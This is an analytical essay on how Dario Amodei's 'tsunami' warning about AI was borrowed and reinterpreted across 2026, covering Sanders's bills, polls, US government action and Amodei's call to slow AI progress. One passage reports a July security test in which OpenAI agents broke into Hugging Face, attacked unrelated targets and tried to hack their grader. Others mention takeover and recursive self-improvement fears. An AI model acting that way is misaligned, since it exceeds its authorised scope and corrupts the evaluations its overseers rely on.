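The clear case of borrowing is the paper by Zen Revista on Zenodo, a repository where researchers upload their own work. Its abstract names Amodei and calls his comparison, which took up a few sentences of a podcast, one of the most consequential public warnings in the history of AI research. The paper argues that the tsunami captures three breaks with the past: automation now threatens mental work more than manual work, AI systems are speeding up their own development, and their demand for electricity could destabilise national grids. Amodei mentions none of these in the tsunami passage. The abstract keeps his point that people are underestimating the wave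 but omits his remark about a trick of the light.

News reports such as Futurism's also took the image from Amodei, since they quote him by name. So did the consultant's advertisement that used his words to sell advice.

Amodei is more likely than Sanders to have borrowed the image. He was in Davos when Georgieva was talking about a tsunami. He also probably recorded the interview within days of Noonan's column, which discussed his essay, and both he and Noonan speak of a tsunami "coming at us". This is still weak evidence, because the phrase is ordinary, nobody has published the exact recording date, and his story is nearly the reverse of hers. The people on the beach in Noonan's story think "It's huge" and wonder which way to run, while those in Amodei's say there is no tsunami.

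### Sanders after the interview

The day after the full episode came out, Sanders gave a long speech on AI in the Senate, but the text in the Congressional Record (2026) does not contain the word "tsunami". He had good reason to borrow the image, because his theme was that Congress was "way, way behind" in understanding what was happening, and a leading AI developer had just complained about the same thing.

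Sanders quoted Amodei by name as calling AI "a general labor substitute for humans" and as saying that we are only a few years from AI that is better than people at essentially everything. He left out Amodei's condition that progress continue at its present rate.

In the same speech, Sanders said researchers in California had told him that AI companies were building a plane while flying it. Since he credited even unnamed researchers for that image, and names Amodei whenever he quotes him, he would probably have credited Amodei for the tsunami image if he had taken it from him.

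Sanders spoke about AI in the Senate again on 22 June, and according to the Congressional Record he mentioned neither a tsunami nor Amodei. By then he had two bills to promote. One, introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt the construction of AI data centres until the government reviews AI products before release, workers share in the gains, and the centres no longer raise electricity prices or harm communities and the environment. The other would transfer half the stock of the major AI companies to a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. An independent commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions that hurt ordinary people.

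On 3 September he went further and announced a bill to pause advanced AI immediately and permanently ban superintelligence, which he defined as a mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would also direct the US government to work with other countries to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The ban would not cover the human-level AI that Amodei had described to Kamath, although the pause might.

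Sanders based his argument for the bill on the companies' own warnings. If their leaders acknowledge that they are losing control of a dangerous technology, he wrote, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. He had been using executives' words like this since at least February, when he read out their predictions at Stanford. Taking predictions from people like Amodei is much more important than taking a metaphor would be, and it is uncomfortable for them because Sanders uses the predictions to argue that someone should stop the people who made them.

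*Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reported on the morning of 2 December that Sanders would make the declaration on the Senate floor that day. It had no legal force because, as *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) pointed out, only the president has that power. Gioino added that Sanders would have a Senate majority behind him when he tried again in January. That majority would not necessarily support the ban, as even Khanna, an ally, had declined to back a moratorium on data centres.

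Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) says the pause would last until new safeguards are in place. Sanders does not mention the tsunami again in the passages of the speech that Giella (2026) quotes in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. He admits that the experts' fears may be misplaced, but says he would "rather be safe than sorry".

### What each speaker wanted from the image

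Amodei was complaining about denial, so his image includes people on the shore who see the water and explain it away. Sanders, at Stanford, described a public that has "not a clue", which is ignorance rather than denial. People who don't know about a danger need information, but those who have seen it and talked themselves out of believing it probably need more than another warning.

In Georgieva's version of the image, the tsunami has been hitting the labour market since 2024. She is often quoted on job losses, but her 60 per cent figure covers every job that AI will affect, "either enhanced or eliminated or transformed". In Davos she worried mainly about young people, because the tasks AI eliminates are usually those that make up entry-level jobs. Fortune (2026) quotes her as asking about AI, "Where are the guardrails?"

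Musk has used the image to argue that some efforts are not worth the trouble. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that he considers saving for retirement pointless, because the supersonic tsunami will bring a world without scarcity. He had earlier compared Doge, his project to overhaul the US government, to clearing a beach of needles and trash, and asked how much a clean beach would matter with "a thousand-foot tsunami about to hit". The Irish Times' *Yes, AI could steal your job* (2026), an essay from the Financial Times, takes that remark from a book by Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff.

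### A wave that nobody makes

The same essay contains the best argument against the metaphor. The writer, who admits having used it for AI too, asks what people can sensibly do about a tsunami. They can forecast where it will strike, prepare, and compensate the victims afterwards, but they would look foolish demanding a say in its speed or direction. The writer adds that the metaphor casts technology executives as "earnest weathermen" who expect thanks for the warning. Futurism had made much the same joke about Amodei in February, but it is obvious enough that the writer could have thought of it independently.

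The essay argues that people decide how technology changes the world, through laws, markets, management and bargaining at work. Its most detailed example is a mine in northern Sweden that uses self-driving trucks. Managers wanted a system to track everyone's position underground, but the miners feared surveillance. The two sides agreed on tags that show where people are and reveal who they are only in an emergency. Amodei had mentioned the human side of the job to Kamath as a reason radiologists are still in work, and the essay adds two more. Cheaper scans can increase the demand for scans, and insurers are nervous about machines that could repeat one mistake at enormous scale.

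These examples show that people can negotiate the effects of AI, but not that they can negotiate its abilities, which were Amodei's subject in the tsunami passage. The Swedish miners could bargain over a system their employer was buying, but they had no say in how capable next year's models would be. For most people, advances in AI's abilities are somewhat like a wave, because they come from elsewhere and without their consent.

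Amodei, however, is one of the few people who do have a say. The metaphor misleads most when he tells Kamath that the tsunami is "coming at us", because he presents himself as one more person in its path. It is much less misleading when Georgieva uses it, because she runs neither an AI company nor a government. Sanders had a different problem, because nobody can slow a tsunami and, according to San José Spotlight, he followed the image with "We have got to slow this thing down". He solved this in later speeches by saying who was responsible. In February he asked who was pushing the AI revolution and named Musk, Jeff Bezos and three other billionaires, and in June he said that AI "was not created out of thin air".

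A few minutes later, Amodei gave Kamath a better image, a car. "We're steering this car towards a good place," he said in The Singju Post's transcript, describing a route around trees and potholes. A car has a driver, a steering wheel and a brake, and Amodei said that it might occasionally have to slow down. The image also covers both sides of the disagreement at Stanford, where Khanna wanted to steer AI and Sanders wanted to slow it down.

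The car image fits Amodei's views much better than the tsunami does, but it also assumes that the destination is good and that the journey should continue, which excludes a permanent ban. Nor does he say who "we" are. If the AI companies are driving, everyone else is a passenger who may want to get out.

The car image also leaves out competing companies. The Irish Times quotes remarks from May in which Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed the need to stay commercially viable and at the frontier of research, as well as geopolitics, pride and ambition. He asked for informed outside critics who would say when the companies were failing. On his account, the companies can choose what to do, but competition gives each a strong reason not to be the first to slow down.

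## Did later events bear the warning out?

In the tsunami passage, Amodei told Kamath that human-level AI was close, that society did not recognise it and that governments had not acted on the risks. He gave no date, so later events cannot strictly refute the forecast, but almost ten months of evidence is enough to judge whether "so close" was a reasonable description. His other two claims are easier to check because they described the situation in February.

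### How close was human-level AI?

The best evidence for Amodei comes from mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that a sign error had spoiled three of the manuscripts. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed part of the space into itself. The paper constructs an operator that does not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026),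 reported that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Generations of mathematicians had failed at some of these problems, so "the level of human intelligence" now understates AI's ability in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model made no progress on roughly nine out of ten, though a human mathematician who made progress on the other 372 would still be the most productive alive.

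The best evidence against him comes from a test of everyday work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (17 November 2026), it reported that no model met the standard it expects of employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

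A score of 82 per cent is further from human level than it sounds, because an employee whose every piece of work fell a bit short would soon lose the job. But Epoch hires skilled researchers, and most people could not meet its standard either. Amodei never told Kamath whether he meant the level of an ordinary person or an expert, and much of the argument about "so close" depends on that.

The two sets of results are fairly consistent, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a report emphasises the right thing. Amodei had told Patel in February that his remaining doubts were about tasks that can't be checked mechanically, and the models still fail at those. Human-level AI, in the sense of matching people across most intellectual tasks, had not arrived by early December, at least in public models. But people who dismissed it in February as a trick of the light would have struggled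 to predict the autumn's mathematical results. "So close" has described the direction well, though it may prove a bit early for office work.

Amodei's wording had changed by November, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". The tsunami metaphor fits that description poorly because it suggests that AI reaches every domain at once.

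### Had people failed to notice?

Many Americans were worried about AI well before the interview. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

Later polls showed stronger public concern about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data (2026) included that poll in a comparison of five surveys, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. On 8 October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reported that 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast,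 while only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly.

Amodei complained that people did not recognise how near human-level AI was, and none of these polls tests that. People can worry about AI for other reasons, such as fake videos, electricity bills or unemployment, and they can fear for human survival while expecting the danger to come in fifty years. The AP-NORC question is the most relevant of the three because people who say that AI is moving too fast have at least noticed its progress, but the pollsters did not ask how advanced they expected it to be in two years.

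*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, 2025) reports an older survey that came closer to asking this. It asked a representative sample of Americans in 2023 when sentient AI would arrive, and the median answer was in five years. Sentience is not the same as intelligence, and respondents may never have thought about the question before. Still, a public that gives this answer does not seem to be explaining the tsunami away. Amodei's complaint probably fitted politicians and commentators better than the public he blamed.

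The Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls also cannot show what Americans thought in February, because they date from a period when AI danger was leading the news. Amodei may have been right in February but no longer right by October.

### Did governments act?

When Amodei told Kamath that there "certainly hasn't been action", he passed over SB 53 and other laws. New York's governor had signed a law similar to SB 53 in December 2025, and the European Union's AI Act had placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. He was closer to the truth about Washington, where Congress had passed no comparable law. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune article published five days before the Kamath episode, recalled that he had used a November 2025 appearance on CBS's *60 Minutes* to ask for heavier regulation. That article's headline may also explain the "deep discomfort"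 in the headline of Fortune's report on the Kamath interview.

The federal government issued an executive order in June asking AI companies to voluntarily submit their most capable models for cybersecurity testing before release, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Amodei thought this was too weak. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered an essay of 10 June in which he called for mandatory testing and a legal power to block or deter dangerous releases.

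Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise and ponderous tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Two hobbits try to rouse him while an army cuts down his forest. This comparison describes government better than the tsunami passage does, because Treebeard is slow rather than in denial.

Two days after the essay, the government did block a release, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They came back on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order itself disclaims any licensing requirement. Axios wrote in July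 that officials who publicly championed deregulation admitted privately that a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

So from June onwards the US government did act, but it was improvising, mostly out of fear of cyberattacks. In early August it set up a voluntary security review for new models. The terms were still unclear in mid-September, according to *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, a Times of Israel report compiled from the news agencies AFP and Reuters. Congress passed no AI legislation. CBS News noted that the House went into recess until after the midterm elections with AI regulation stalled.

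Amodei had also told Kamath that the inaction was due to the public not having become aware of the risks. The autumn of 2026 was a reasonable test of this theory, which did only moderately well. With most Americans worried and an election close, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, an Axios report (Berkowitz, 2026), described legislators as "begging" the Speaker to keep the House in session. Awareness produced pressure but not a law, probably because the president opposed anything that might lose the United States its lead over China, an objection that public awareness does not remove.

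### The slowdown call

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

Senior colleagues agreed with him in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. NDTV also quoted Hubinger as saying that the risk from present models is low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build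 better AI systems, and said this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

Coxon's case made it much harder to argue that Anthropic's staff were feigning fear to impress investors. He left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He also said that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private, the opposite of what Landymore had suspected in February. But one former employee's word doesn't settle what Amodei privately believes, and a sincere warning can still help sales.

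Amodei published his appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on Saturday 12 September. He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a security test. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

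His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law makes certain forms of coordination difficult.
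3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, and to verify that they complied.

He was not proposing a halt to training. He said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when many people first called for one, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying their dangers would, in his view, have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He argued that current models were worth studying for an extra year or two.

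The second step is the weak point. Amodei says the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. If that lead is short, the slowdown must be too. The first step only makes it possible to check whether a company is keeping its promises, and doesn't slow anyone down by itself.

The appeal was less of a change of mind than it seemed. Amodei had told Kamath that the industry might occasionally need to slow down a bit, and Anthropic had raised the idea again in June. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July he joined more than 1,200 employees of AI companies in signing a statement that asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down if necessary.

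Amodei's view of how fast AI was advancing had changed. In February he told Patel that the technology was advancing roughly as he expected. In September, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called the rate of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down" and admitted to the broadcaster that he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress. This supports the warning but undermines the method behind it. He had told Kamath that anyone could predict the future simply by extrapolating a curve, but progress sped up and surprised him too.

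He also shifted some of the blame to the industry. In February he had blamed the public for explaining the tsunami away. In September a CBS News headline about AI risks quoted him as saying, "For too long the industry lied." If it did, people had some excuse for dismissing the tsunami.

### Rivals, critics and the White House

Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. At 12:30 p.m. New York time, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would accept similar outside oversight. That evening, Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz thought the day might "go down as the day AI changed", but said the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant.

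David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Anthropic could point out that it had accepted evaluators unilaterally, but it had not slowed down.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a better objection, which holds even if the warning is entirely true. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thought people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

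On 13 September, when asked about a slowdown, President Trump said that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". This is the closest anyone has come to the denial Amodei described in the tsunami passage. But Trump also said that "whoever wins AI wins", so he accepted that AI would become enormously powerful and doubted only that it would be dangerous.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kanchwala (2026) told Indian readers in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press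 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting incidents.

Amodei was more generous about the accord, writing in November that it advocated steps similar to his own use of evaluators, who had by then started work at Anthropic. He then outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Almost everything he had asked governments for in September was still voluntary in early December.

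### September's coverage and February's

The tsunami remark had reached most Indian readers through one wire story, and the slowdown call reached some of them the same way. The Free Press Journal, which had printed the IANS text in February, ran a story from another agency, ANI, titled *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down* (2026). Its headline gives Altman's and Musk's support almost as much space as the appeal itself, whereas Indian headlines in February had named only Amodei.

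The subject had also changed. Indian outlets had used the Kamath interview to write about coding, careers and IT firms. In September, the Hindustan Times filed two articles under world news. *Could AI kill humans?* (2026) reported Amodei's remark to CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026) grouped him with Altman and Musk. The tone was more frightening than in February, but the story was now an American one, and Kamath was not there to ask what it meant for Bangalore.

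The news spread much faster in Greece and the German-speaking countries than the podcast had. Euronews had a German report online at 6:25 p.m. Central European time, less than two and a half hours after the essay came out and five minutes before Altman's reply. The report linked to versions in a dozen other languages, including Greek, so the Greek and German versions came from one newsroom.

Euronews' *Anthropic-Chef Dario Amodei fordert KI-Unternehmen auf, wegen Superintelligenz-Risiken zu bremsen* ("Anthropic chief Dario Amodei urges AI companies to brake because of superintelligence risks", 2026) was quietly sceptical. Its summary noted that Anthropic had admitted only days earlier that people were using its models for cyberattacks, propaganda and risky biological experiments. The IANS story had included nothing so unwelcome to Amodei. The Swiss news site Watson was more straightforward,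 reporting in *«Wir müssen die KI-Entwicklung bremsen»* (Grünig, 2026) that "now the Anthropic chief is sounding the alarm too". This wording is odd, since Amodei had been sounding it for years and Musk and Altman were agreeing with him. Bilanz, also Swiss, later expressed open disbelief with its comparison to Ferrari.

In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Coxon's warning had spread when so many others had not. Some of the reasons Amodei drew more attention in September than in February are fairly plain. In February he had offered a metaphor in the middle of a long podcast. In September he made a specific request, a few days after a resignation and a few weeks after a real break-in, and his main rivals endorsed it the same day.

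The word "tsunami" does not appear in the report from AFP and Reuters, in Berkowitz's hour-by-hour account, or in the Indian, German and Swiss headlines. Amodei didn't use it either when he gave his reasons for slowing down. In November he did return to another comparison he had made to Kamath, that of a journey, writing that the industry had to steer in the right direction and also "slow down enough to navigate it safely".
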